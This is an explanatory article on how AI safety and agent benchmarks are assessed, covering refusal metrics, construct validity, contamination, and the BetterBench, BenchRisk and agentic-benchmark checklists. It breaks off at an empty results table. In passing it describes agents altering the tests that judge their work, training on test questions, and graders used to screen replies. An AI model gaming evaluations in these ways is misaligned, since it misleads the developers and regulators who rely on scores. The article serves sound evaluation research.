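# Quality checklists for AI benchmarks, and whether they can detect evaluations that only look rigorous

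## What does it mean to assess a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks with a metric, the rule that turns a system's results on those tasks into a number. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and companies and governments use them to help make decisions about those systems. A safety benchmark is meant to show how likely a system is to cause harm or help somebody cause it. Assessing a benchmark itself, rather than the systems tested on it, is called meta-evaluation.

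The quality of these tests matters because people act on the scores. Developers report them when they release a model. In *BetterBench*, an early checklist for judging benchmarks, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) also point to the place of benchmarks in public policy, for instance in the European Union's AI Act. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system a single overall grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to release it, buy it or permit its use. On 1 December 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index based mostly on refusals of harmful requests. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as an aid for users and decision-makers choosing a model. Yet Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), the policy brief on the *BetterBench* work, reports large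 differences in quality even among benchmarks that developers and policymakers widely rely on.

### The parts of a benchmark

The simplest safety benchmarks count refusals. Suppose a team writes 500 requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as a request for working ransomware, and counts how many a model refuses. The 500 requests are the tasks. The harness is the code that sends each request to the model, along with any settings and standing instructions, and saves the reply. The grader, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, marks each reply as a refusal or not. The metric is the share of requests refused, so a model that refuses 480 of the 500 scores 96%. The claim, usually a sentence in an abstract or a press release, is that the model is safe to offer to the public.

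Real benchmarks have the same parts, with more in each. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, has about 1,010 adversarial requests written by experts, a separate marking scheme for each request, and a panel of language models that grades the responses. It reports one score for harmful content and another for refusals of harmless requests.

### How each part can fail

A fault can sit in any one of these parts while the paper still reads well.

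The usual problem with the tasks is what the team left out. All 500 requests might state a criminal purpose outright, which a real attacker has no reason to do. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much this can matter. CAISI tested a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the model 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that required working step by step towards an exploit for a known software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. CAISI published both results and concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks. A team that ran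 only the 30 requests could have published an accurate, high refusal rate and left readers to infer that the safeguards worked.

The harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a measure similar to the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, to which the model's reply did not further the harm. The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), and 99.53% on the company's own chat site with a near-final version of its system prompt. Replies that furthered the harm were therefore about eleven times as common in the first setup. Anthropic reports both figures. A paper that reported only the second would look just as careful, but it would mislead a business that planned to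 build on the model without a system prompt.

Graders can be very crude. To find refusals, *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of a reply for phrases such as "sorry", "i cannot" and "as an ai". *UniSAFE* reports a manual check showing that the list caught every refusal by the models tested. With a different model, the same list could count "Sorry to hear that, here is how" as a refusal and miss a refusal that opened with a sentence about laboratory safety. Language models used as graders also make mistakes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the yes-or-no judge it had chosen to detect successful attacks reported them in 61 to 70% of replies to harmless, plainly worded requests that contained no attack. Scores also depend on how strictly a developer chooses to grade. Anthropic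 grades conservatively and marks down some replies that discourage drug use but include procedural detail, which explains part of the gap between 94.67% and a perfect score.

A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100%, so Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how far refusal rate alone can mislead. It gave 19 models protein-design requests in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests, and the model that best distinguished dangerous targets from benign ones ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

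A low refusal rate can also be misleading. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one base model explicitly refused 46.0% of openly harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%. A drug-discovery agent built on the same model refused only 8.7% but gave a successful harmful answer to just 1.3%. Most of the agent's replies were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

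Assessing a benchmark also means examining the reported score. If the 500 requests are a random sample of the kind that matters, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so its lead over a score of 95% in a league table could be due to chance. An average can also hide where the failures fell. If 20 of the 500 requests concern nerve agents, a model that answers all 20 but handles the other 480 correctly still scores 96%.

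The claim can overreach even when everything before it is sound. Going from "the model refused 480 of these 500 requests" to "the model is safe" turns a fact about the requests into a prediction about what people will do with the model. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often treat refusal rates and similar measures as if they were real-world outcomes. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

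### Construct validity, reliability and contamination

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. They ask whether a questionnaire has construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Researchers choose a task to test a phenomenon, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In the refusal example, the phenomenon might be the model's tendency to help with serious harm, and construct validity is the degree to which 96% is evidence about that tendency.

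Construct validity has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on some but badly on others. The 500 requests should cover the harms that matter, and the score should predict misuse after release. The score should also agree with other measures of the same tendency and not depend on things it isn't meant to measure, such as a general oversensitivity to words like "poison".

Reliability is a narrower property. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows earlier work in defining it as test-retest consistency, meaning that a repeated measurement should give the same result. In the example, a second run should score near 96%, and a second grader should mark the same replies the same way. Weidener and colleagues sent every request to every model five times, had three language models from companies other than the tested model's maker label each reply, and calculated how far the three agreed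 beyond chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly and still miss much of what it should cover. For instance, a model that refuses everything would score 100% on every run of the benchmark in the example.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If the 500 requests are on the public web, a developer may train on them, perhaps to teach the model to refuse. The model then refuses those 500 but may still answer the same questions when they are reworded. The score stays repeatable, so a reliability check will not detect the contamination.

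Contamination is a familiar worry with capability tests and one reason evaluators keep some tests private. Z.ai cited standard coding benchmarks when it placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software benchmark. Contamination could explain the discrepancy, but so could the differences in content between the tests.

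### Four kinds of evidence

Someone judging a benchmark can read what its authors wrote, inspect its code, try to break it, or study many models' scores on it.

Reading a benchmark's documentation and code is the easiest and most common way to assess it. Reuel and colleagues score papers, official websites and code repositories, counting only material that the benchmark's developers released. A reader of the refusal paper can find out whether the team defined "harmful", explained its choice of requests, gave margins of error and admitted what it had left out. Reading can also reveal a missing experiment. Zhang and colleagues went through eleven papers on disguised attacks and two benchmarks of excessive refusal to see whether anyone had measured refusals of harmless requests in the same disguise. But a reader has to take the description on trust. If the paper describes a validated grader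 and the code contains a 20-character phrase search, the paper still gets credit for the validated grader.

An auditor can settle that sort of question by inspecting the code, which shows which standing instructions the harness sends and whether it counts a failed connection as a refusal. On benchmarks for AI agents, the auditor can also ask whether only a system with the target capability could solve the task, and whether the grader reports success only when the system has solved it. Reading the code cannot establish that the idea behind the benchmark is right, because software with no bugs can still send 500 badly chosen requests.

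An adversarial audit is an attempt to get a high score without doing the tasks. A program of a few lines can score 100% on the refusal benchmark by answering every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This result holds however well the benchmark's paper is written. It proves that a high score is possible without any judgement about harm, but not that any real model earned its score that way. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound either, since a later auditor may find an exploit that the first one missed.

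An assessor can examine the pattern of scores using only results from a range of AI models, without the paper or the code. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for analysing such results with the formal models that psychologists use to test their questionnaires.

Even a small table of scores can show that a test has stopped separating models. Zhang and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in plain text, and refusal rates ranged from 38% to 95%. When they disguised the requests by swapping letters for look-alike characters, as some attackers do, the same models refused between 91% and 99%. On harmless requests in the same disguise, refusal rates ranged from 30% to 99%. One model refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. It is hard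 to tell from scores why a test has stopped separating models. It is also hard to detect a weakness that every tested model shares, because it doesn't produce a difference between their scores.

### What "only looks rigorous" means

An evaluation merely looks rigorous if it has visible signs of good method, such as expert authors, hundreds of tasks, public code or narrow margins of error, but would give much the same result whether or not the model was dangerous. These signs still have some value.

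Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this into arithmetic. Divide the probability of the observed result if the risk is high by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more a reader should learn. For a test of n independent requests with no harmful reply, the ratio is

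[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

where p₁ is the rate of harmful replies from a high-risk model and p₀ the rate from an acceptable one. Suppose that the high-risk model does harm once in 1,000 requests and the acceptable one once in 2,000. After 520 requests without a single harmful reply the ratio is 0.77. A reader who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance of high risk at about 44%, hardly down from 50%. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result brings that chance down to about 7%. So one benchmark can be good evidence about a common harm and nearly empty about a rare one, and to call an evaluation rigorous without naming the hazard is to leave the judgement half made.

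More requests help only if the two kinds of model respond to them differently. Kaur shows that when a test draws harm from high-risk and acceptable models at the same rate, the ratio is exactly 1 for any n. This can easily happen with the invented benchmark. A model that would help a tactful attacker and a model that would help no attacker both refuse a blunt demand for ransomware, so 5,000 more blunt demands would not tell them apart. How much difference is enough is a matter of choice, and Kaur works with thresholds such as a twofold or tenfold change in the odds.

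A team can meet this definition by honest mistake. Safety tests are prone to such mistakes because they usually count the absence of a harmful answer as safe, even when the model simply couldn't read a garbled request. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in measuring instruments, six of which made models look safer than they were. One of the twelve was in their own instrument and forced them to withdraw a result.

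## How does a checklist turn a benchmark into a score?

Honest mistakes in a benchmark often show in its paper or code, but one reviewer may check the margins of error while another looks for signs that the questions have leaked. A document checklist specifies what every reviewer should look for and how many points each finding is worth, so that readers can compare benchmarks.

BetterBench, a checklist by Reuel and colleagues (2024), gives points for good practice, such as defining the tested capability or answering users' bug reports. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, which instead lists ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision and gives points for what the benchmark's developers did to prevent them.

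### Where BetterBench's criteria came from

Reuel and colleagues started from the literature on benchmarking in AI and in fields such as transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics. Some advice carried over directly. For example, researchers who compare protein sequences need each other's data and scripts to reproduce a result, and BetterBench has criteria for both. The team then interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, AI researchers, and people who build or use models and benchmarks. The interviews had no fixed questions, but in each one the interviewer showed the criteria and asked for comments.

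The score leaves out many sensible ideas. The team kept a criterion only if a benchmark's developers could act on it, and if authors and interviewees agreed that they should. It moved matters that depend on context or that an outsider can't easily verify, such as resistance to cheating, to a separate list of advice. It left construct validity out of the score as an open problem, because judging it would take experts in each benchmark's field. A careful outsider can check the remaining 46 criteria from published material, but they are not necessarily the ones that matter most to someone who relies on the result.

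The criteria cover four stages of a benchmark's life. A fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because most of the benchmarks the team looked at were still in use.

| Stage | Number of criteria | Examples | Average for 24 benchmarks (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Developers define the tested capability, involve experts in the field and report human performance | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | Developers publish the evaluation code and a script that replicates their results | 6.2 |
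| Documentation | 19 | Developers explain how they collected the data, discuss limitations and report statistical significance | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Developers check the code every year, answer users and name a contact | 9.6 |

### Scoring a benchmark by hand

For each criterion, reviewers give 15 points if the benchmark meets it fully, 10 if it meets it partly, 5 if the developers acknowledge the issue without dealing with it, and 0 if they do neither. Written guidelines explain how to apply these levels to each criterion. A team that reports how well humans do on its test gets 10 points, or 15 if it also explains how it measured them. A team that grades automatically gets 10 points, or 15 if it also describes how it validated the grader and reports the result. The invented refusal benchmark of 500 harmful requests would get 10 points for grading with a simple phrase search, or 15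 if its team also published a manual check of that search.

Three of the authors first scored the same benchmark independently and compared notes to find ambiguities in the guidelines. At least two authors then reviewed each benchmark separately and had to agree on a final score. A third reviewer was available to settle disputes, but the pairs always reached a consensus, which doesn't show how much their initial scores differed.

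Maintenance has only three criteria, so it is the easiest stage to work through. Suppose that reviewers find the following about the refusal benchmark:

- In the past year the team has edited only the introductory text file in its code repository, and has not stated that it tested the code. The guidelines give 5 points.
- The team has acknowledged every problem that users reported within three months, but has not resolved them all. That earns 10 points.
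- The paper names a corresponding author with contact details, which is worth 15 points.

The maintenance score is (5 + 10 + 15) / 3 = 10. Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark with a mean of 10 reasonably good, because on average it at least partly meets the criteria. The refusal benchmark just reaches 10, even though nobody knows whether its code still runs, because the points for an easily found email address offset those lost for the missing test.

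Reviewers leave out any criterion that doesn't apply. If no human could attempt a task, for instance, they drop the criterion on human performance and divide the design total by 13 instead of 14.

Some of the rules only roughly measure what the team wanted to know. A repository with no open problem reports gets full marks for its feedback channel, but it may have none because nobody uses the benchmark. The authors admit this in a footnote and explain that they preferred an imperfect measure of maintenance to none.

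The design average stands on its own as the design score. The other three stages combine into a usability score:

U = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the average scores for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of criteria that apply in each category. If every criterion applies, those numbers are 10, 19 and 3. Suppose the refusal benchmark, with its 10 for maintenance, scores 6 for implementation and 11 for documentation. Its usability score is then (60 + 209 + 30) / 32, or about 9.3, which is slightly below the threshold.

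The formula weights every criterion equally, so a stage with more criteria has more influence. Documentation accounts for 59% of the usability score here and maintenance for 9%. If the team abandoned the benchmark and its maintenance score fell from 10 to 0, the usability score would drop only from 9.3 to 8.4.

### What BetterBench found

Reuel and colleagues scored 16 benchmarks for foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) and 8 for other AI systems, such as programs that learn to play video games. They prioritized widely used benchmarks. Implementation was by far the weakest stage, with an average score of 6.2. The foundation-model benchmarks averaged 5.5 on it, compared with 7.5 for the others.

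Much of the weakness was in reproducing results. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script to replicate the results in their original paper, and another four had a script for only some of the results. The average mark on this criterion was 3.75 out of 15. Only three benchmarks had a build status on their code repository, which shows automatically whether the latest version of the code passes its tests.

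For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or any other measure of uncertainty. Readers of their leaderboards therefore can't tell whether a one-point lead is real or due to chance.

The lowest overall score was 5.5, for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was then standard in model announcements. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, scored 11.0. Anthropic reported results on both when it introduced Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality. The UK's AI Safety Institute also included both in Inspect, its software for testing models.

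MMLU's 5.5 is low, since a benchmark whose developers acknowledged every criterion and fulfilled none would score 5.0. The 5.5 measures how well the developers explained, packaged and maintained MMLU. It doesn't estimate how many of MMLU's answers are wrong, so a model's MMLU score could still be quite accurate.

An overall score can also hide large differences between stages. In the version of their paper submitted to the NeurIPS conference, Reuel and colleagues ranked all 24 benchmarks on each stage. MMLU came last in design, documentation and maintenance, but four benchmarks did worse in implementation. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, came first in documentation and third from last in maintenance. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark, which later became AILuminate, had the best design score.

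Design and usability scores tended to rise together across the 24 benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.69. The most likely reason is that careful teams are careful about most things. If so, a BetterBench score partly measures a team's general diligence and is weak evidence about any particular flaw.

The abstract of Reuel and colleagues' paper lists 40 practices and 25 benchmarks on the conference's website, but the paper itself has 46 and 24.

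The team also promised a "living repository" that would grow as new benchmarks appeared, but there is little sign of growth so far. In September 2026 the home page of the BetterBench website still described 24 benchmarks and 46 criteria, and still invited visitors to meet the team at the 2024 conference in Vancouver. Anyone can submit a benchmark or ask for a new assessment, and the team promises to update the site's database page over time. It may have added entries there without changing the home page. But the large models of 2026 are tested on benchmarks that did not exist when the team chose its 24, and a buyer who wants to know about those benchmarks needs a current list.

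### How BenchRisk counts points

BenchRisk began while MLCommons was building version 0.5 of its safety benchmark. The developers listed problems they had noticed that could give people a false sense of safety, along with the fixes they had adopted. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for the next version, AILuminate, and found others. McGregor and colleagues turned the list into a general scheme by applying it to one benchmark after another and adding whatever was missing. They also took five new failure modes and 19 new mitigations from BetterBench's questions.

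A failure mode is a way in which a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a decision, and a mitigation is a step that makes the failure less likely or less serious. The finished scheme has 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, sorted under five dimensions:

- correctness, or freedom from bias in the scores
- consistency, or freedom from chance variation
- comprehensiveness, or how well the tasks cover the stated use
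- intelligibility, or how likely users are to understand the result
- longevity, or how long the benchmark keeps these qualities after release.

The scoring follows the way security specialists assess risks to computer systems, in particular guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1. A value below 0.25 stands for minor damage to the benchmark's usefulness, and a value from 0.75 up stands for a catastrophe, such as an immediate and permanent loss of all usefulness. The risk is

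risk = severity × likelihood

and the likelihood always starts at 1. In other words, reviewers assume that everything on the list will go wrong unless the developers have done something about it. The benchmark earns points for the difference between the risk at the start and the risk that remains. For a failure mode with severity s, and a mitigation that cuts severity by a share a and likelihood by a share b, that is

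points = s − s(1 − a)(1 − b)

One longevity failure is that model developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until its score goes up. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, a mitigation that cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 but doesn't change the severity. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gains 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, which the paper rounds to 0.6. WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language, gains no points here because it doesn't restrict runs.

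When developers adopt several mitigations, each one reduces the risk left by the others. If two mitigations each halve the likelihood, it falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With a severity of 0.8, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The total gain is 0.6 points, with 0.4 from the first mitigation and only 0.2 from the second. The result would be the same if the second had halved the severity instead.

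Multiplying in this way assumes that the mitigations work independently, and they may not. Suppose a team keeps its questions on its own servers and also makes every user sign a promise not to train on them. One careless employee who posts the questions online could defeat both protections, so the true likelihood of trouble is closer to 0.5 than to 0.25. The severities and cuts are also expert judgements. Nobody has counted how often unlimited runs ruined benchmarks across a sample of hundreds, so the decimals are useful for ranking concerns but are not measured failure rates.

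Benchmarks can also address the same failure in different ways. For example, a developer could build a benchmark's grader into its product and use it to screen replies before anyone sees them, a failure with a severity of 0.9. AILuminate earns about 0.7 points by keeping its grader secret. WinoGrande earns about 0.8 because its grader is only a list of correct answers, which nobody would have a legitimate reason to build into a product.

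Reviewers add up the points in each dimension and rescale the total so that 0 means no reduction in the listed risk and 100 means none is left. If a dimension had two failure modes, with severities of 0.8 and 0.4, and a benchmark earned 0.56 points on the first and none on the second, its score would be 0.56 / 1.2 × 100, or about 47.

### The BenchRisk scores

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks. The table below lists ten that test for harmful or biased behaviour, then four that test capability, for comparison.

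| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Harmful replies from chat systems | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ToxiGen | Open and implied hate speech | 10 | 52 | 34 | 82 | 66 | 49 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Forerunner of AILuminate | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |
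| DecodingTrust, toxicity | Toxic text | 5 | 34 | 57 | 57 | 48 | 40 |
| AIR-Bench | Risks named in laws and company policies | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | Attempts to draw out harmful replies | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |
| DecodingTrust, privacy | Leaks of private data from training | 0 | 38 | 42 | 21 | 39 | 28 |
| BOLD | Bias in free text | 8 | 17 | 47 | 22 | 36 | 26 |
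| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations of a text | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| ARC-AGI, private | Learning to solve new puzzles | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public | The same, with published puzzles | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

AILuminate, which some of the BenchRisk authors helped to build, has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. The other safety benchmarks score much lower, and four of the five lowest means belong to benchmarks of harm, bias or privacy. This is concerning because a buyer or regulator is more likely to act on a safety result than on a puzzle score.

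The original table also gives each benchmark's lowest score in any dimension, which can matter more than the mean. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean, 51, largely because it scores 86 for consistency, but it scores 4 for longevity. Someone using it to compare today's models would get very steady numbers, but the test's answers may have been in the training data for years.

Nearly all the benchmarks scored low on comprehensiveness, and none scored above 59. Sixteen of the 26 had no measures to address the risk of defining their task too broadly to cover it. McGregor and colleagues point out that any team could improve its comprehensiveness score by claiming less. If the invented refusal benchmark were described as testing only refusals of openly criminal requests in English, its 500 requests might cover that subject fairly well.

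Correctness suffers when developers don't know where their questions came from. AILuminate and AIR-Bench openly used language models to write some of their test material, and paid crowd workers may have secretly used chatbots too. A model may score higher or lower on questions it wrote itself, and only an experiment can show which. A team can compare the model that helped write the questions with models that did not, and drop the questions if it finds an unfair advantage.

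The scores are based on public material, so a team that took precautions without publishing them got no credit. McGregor and colleagues expect many scores to rise once benchmark developers report their own practices, and they invite the public to propose new failure modes and corrections. In June 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page still listed 26 benchmarks, 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations.

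### Why private tests score higher on longevity

The longevity scores are the most lopsided in the table. Six of the 26 benchmarks score 0, another 14 score between 4 and 11, and only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI score above 28. This is mostly because academics built the other benchmarks and are under pressure to publish their data so that others can reproduce their work. The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where both BetterBench and BenchRisk appeared, strongly encourages this.

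ARC-AGI has both a private and a public version, which allows a nearly controlled comparison. The private version scores 52 for longevity and the public version scores 9. In every other dimension the two are within seven points of each other, and they tie on comprehensiveness and consistency. Almost the entire gap between their mean scores comes from keeping the puzzles secret and running the test as a competition.

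AILuminate has another reason for secrecy. Its grader is a language model, and a company that obtained it could use it to check every reply before sending it and block any marked as unsafe. The company's product would then get a perfect score, and the public could see a top safety grade on a product that still sends the dangerous replies the grader wrongly marks as safe.

It is unclear whether a high longevity score predicts a longer useful life. McGregor and colleagues measured how quickly AI systems overtook the reported human score on seven benchmarks that were at least a year old. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI test. But they warn that seven benchmarks are far too few for a conclusion, and ARC-AGI's puzzles may simply have been harder for the systems of the time.

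### Should developers publish their test data?

A team that follows either BetterBench or BenchRisk to the letter will lose points on the other. McGregor and colleagues say that BetterBench's criterion for access to the test data is in "direct tension" with several of the longevity failures listed in BenchRisk.

Reuel and colleagues don't require developers to put the questions on the open web. A team worried about contamination can host them privately and still get the full 15 points, as long as others have some way to run the evaluation. Keeping the code private is harder to reconcile with a high score. Full marks for evaluation code require public code for every metric, and full marks for replication require a script that reproduces every result in the paper. A team that withheld both could lose 30 points across the ten implementation criteria, which would lower its stage average by 3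 points. That is a large loss, since the typical benchmark averages only 6.2 for the stage. However, Reuel and colleagues designed BetterBench for public benchmarks and leave private ones to future work.

The two teams disagree because they have different ideas of what a benchmark is for. Reuel and colleagues use an older definition, in which a benchmark is something researchers share to compare methods. McGregor and colleagues changed the end of that definition, so that a benchmark is something people use to inform their decisions. They accept that downloadable tests may speed up research and don't want every benchmark to adopt their mitigations.

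Publishing a test lets outsiders check it. If the 500 refusal requests are public, a chemist can notice that none concerns nerve agents, and a security specialist can object that real attackers don't announce their crimes. Other researchers can find wrong answers, rerun the test on their own models and see which questions a model fails, which helps them improve it. If the test is secret, readers have to take the operator's word for all of this. They also have to trust that the operator took the precautions that earn longevity points, because BenchRisk's maintainers do not plan to ask developers for evidence of their practices.

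The argument for keeping test questions secret is that published questions can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Scores can then keep improving even though the test measures very little. A developer doesn't have to cheat for this to happen, because programs that collect training text from the web may pick up the questions without anyone noticing.

Reuel and colleagues give points for ways of publishing that reduce this danger. Benchmark developers can encrypt the questions, which stops ordinary web crawlers from reading them. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into every file. A company can then search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, and outsiders can look for signs that a model has seen it. But nobody can force a company to run that search, so a canary string helps prevent accidental contamination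 but doesn't stop a model developer who wants the higher score.

For a test that decides whether a company may release a model, the case for secrecy seems stronger the more the company gains from a good result and the more easily it could train on the questions. Secrecy prevents outside scrutiny, but a team can restore some of it by letting a few independent experts inspect the questions and the grader in confidence, publishing a sample of questions, or releasing the whole set once it has replaced the test. The case for openness is stronger for a research benchmark that has little effect on money or regulation, because errors that nobody can find may do more damage than leaks.

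Secrecy also becomes less effective the more a test is used. Over four years of competitions, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on the private ARC-AGI puzzles, and the test's creators now think the results are overfitted, meaning that systems have adapted to those particular puzzles. A team that submits a hundred variants of a program and keeps the one with the best score learns a little about the puzzles without seeing them, and thousands of such choices add up. McGregor and colleagues responded by proposing a new failure mode for their list, because the existing failure mode covered only tests that developers could run an unlimited number of times.

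## How are benchmarks for AI agents checked?

Reviewers who use BetterBench or BenchRisk work mainly from what a benchmark's developers have published. Published descriptions reveal less about agentic benchmarks, in which an AI system uses tools to take many actions in an environment and a grader judges the outcome. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate checklist for these benchmarks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. When they suspected a flaw in a benchmark, they ran experiments to check whether it was real and how much it changed the scores.

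Benchmarks for agents need their own checks because both the task and the grading are more complicated than in an exam. A multiple-choice test only requires sending the model a question and comparing one letter with the answer key. An agent that has to repair a program needs a copy of the program, the right versions of other software and perhaps a working website. Any of these can break, and some may give away the answer. The agent returns edited files, which the grader can't just compare with a key because many different edits could be correct.

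### Two conditions for a valid result

Zhu and colleagues define a rigorous evaluation by two equivalences. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Together they form a chain:

target capability ⇔ task solved ⇔ grader reports success

If both equivalences hold, every pass is evidence that the agent has the capability, and every failure is evidence that it lacks it. Each equivalence can fail in either direction, so there are four possible kinds of error.

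| What goes wrong | Condition broken | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent without the capability finds a shortcut | Task validity | False pass | The agent can alter the tests that will judge its work |
| A capable agent can't solve the task | Task validity | False failure | A website blocks the agent for sending too many requests |
| The grader accepts a wrong outcome | Outcome validity | False pass | The tests miss a bug |
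| The grader rejects a right outcome | Outcome validity | False failure | The answer key allows only one of several correct answers |

On a test of hacking ability, a false pass makes a system look more dangerous than it is, and a false failure makes it look safer.

SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software, has a clear example of a false pass. One task concerns seaborn, a Python charting library, which mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to two columns of paired numbers. The test deletes both numbers from the same few pairs. One agent's patch passed because it dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works in that case. But if one pair lacked its first number and another lacked its second, the columns would still be equally long and the patch would pair the wrong numbers.

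No real benchmark can satisfy the equivalences literally, because capable agents sometimes make mistakes and weak ones sometimes guess correctly. The equivalences are more useful as a guide to systematic errors, which don't average out over repeated runs.

### The items and the scoring

Zhu and colleagues drew the checklist's 43 items from their experience building benchmarks, from good practice and known faults in 17 widely used agentic benchmarks, and from fields such as software testing.

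Ten items concern task validity. For example, reviewers check that the agent cannot access the correct answers and that the harness clears everything left over from the previous task. They also check whether the developers investigated odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right words must handle negation, since "not refundable" contains "refundable". If a language model does the grading, reviewers look for evidence that it is accurate. A grader that checks the final state of a database or computer should also check the parts the agent had no reason to change, in case the agent damaged them.

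The last 13 items cover reporting. Developers should give margins of error, estimate how much any known flaws affect the scores, and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate such an estimate on BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. They put the share of wrong answers in its key at 11.65%. If e is that share and p₀ is a system's score against the faulty key, their estimate of the true score is

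p = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

The formula lowers the top system's score from 74.9% to 69.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, and the system's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. The formula assumes that a system marked wrong against a faulty answer must have been right. This favors weak systems, which can easily give a different wrong answer. For example, one system that scored 6.3% gets an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%.

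A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies and, unlike in BetterBench, there is no partial credit. Reviewers skip items that don't apply, average the rest within each part, and then average the three parts to get the overall score. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, satisfied all 10 task-validity items, 4 of the 8 outcome-validity items that applied to it, and 6 of the 13 reporting items. Its scores for the three parts are 100%, 50% and 46.2%, so its overall score is 65.4%.

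Other teams can use the checklist too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, applies it to its own benchmark. The results below come from Zhu and colleagues' assessments.

### Results for ten benchmarks

The team assessed ten popular benchmarks with public code or data. The scores come from the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The last column gives the largest new error the team measured in its experiments.

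| Benchmark | What agents do | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Overall | Largest new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
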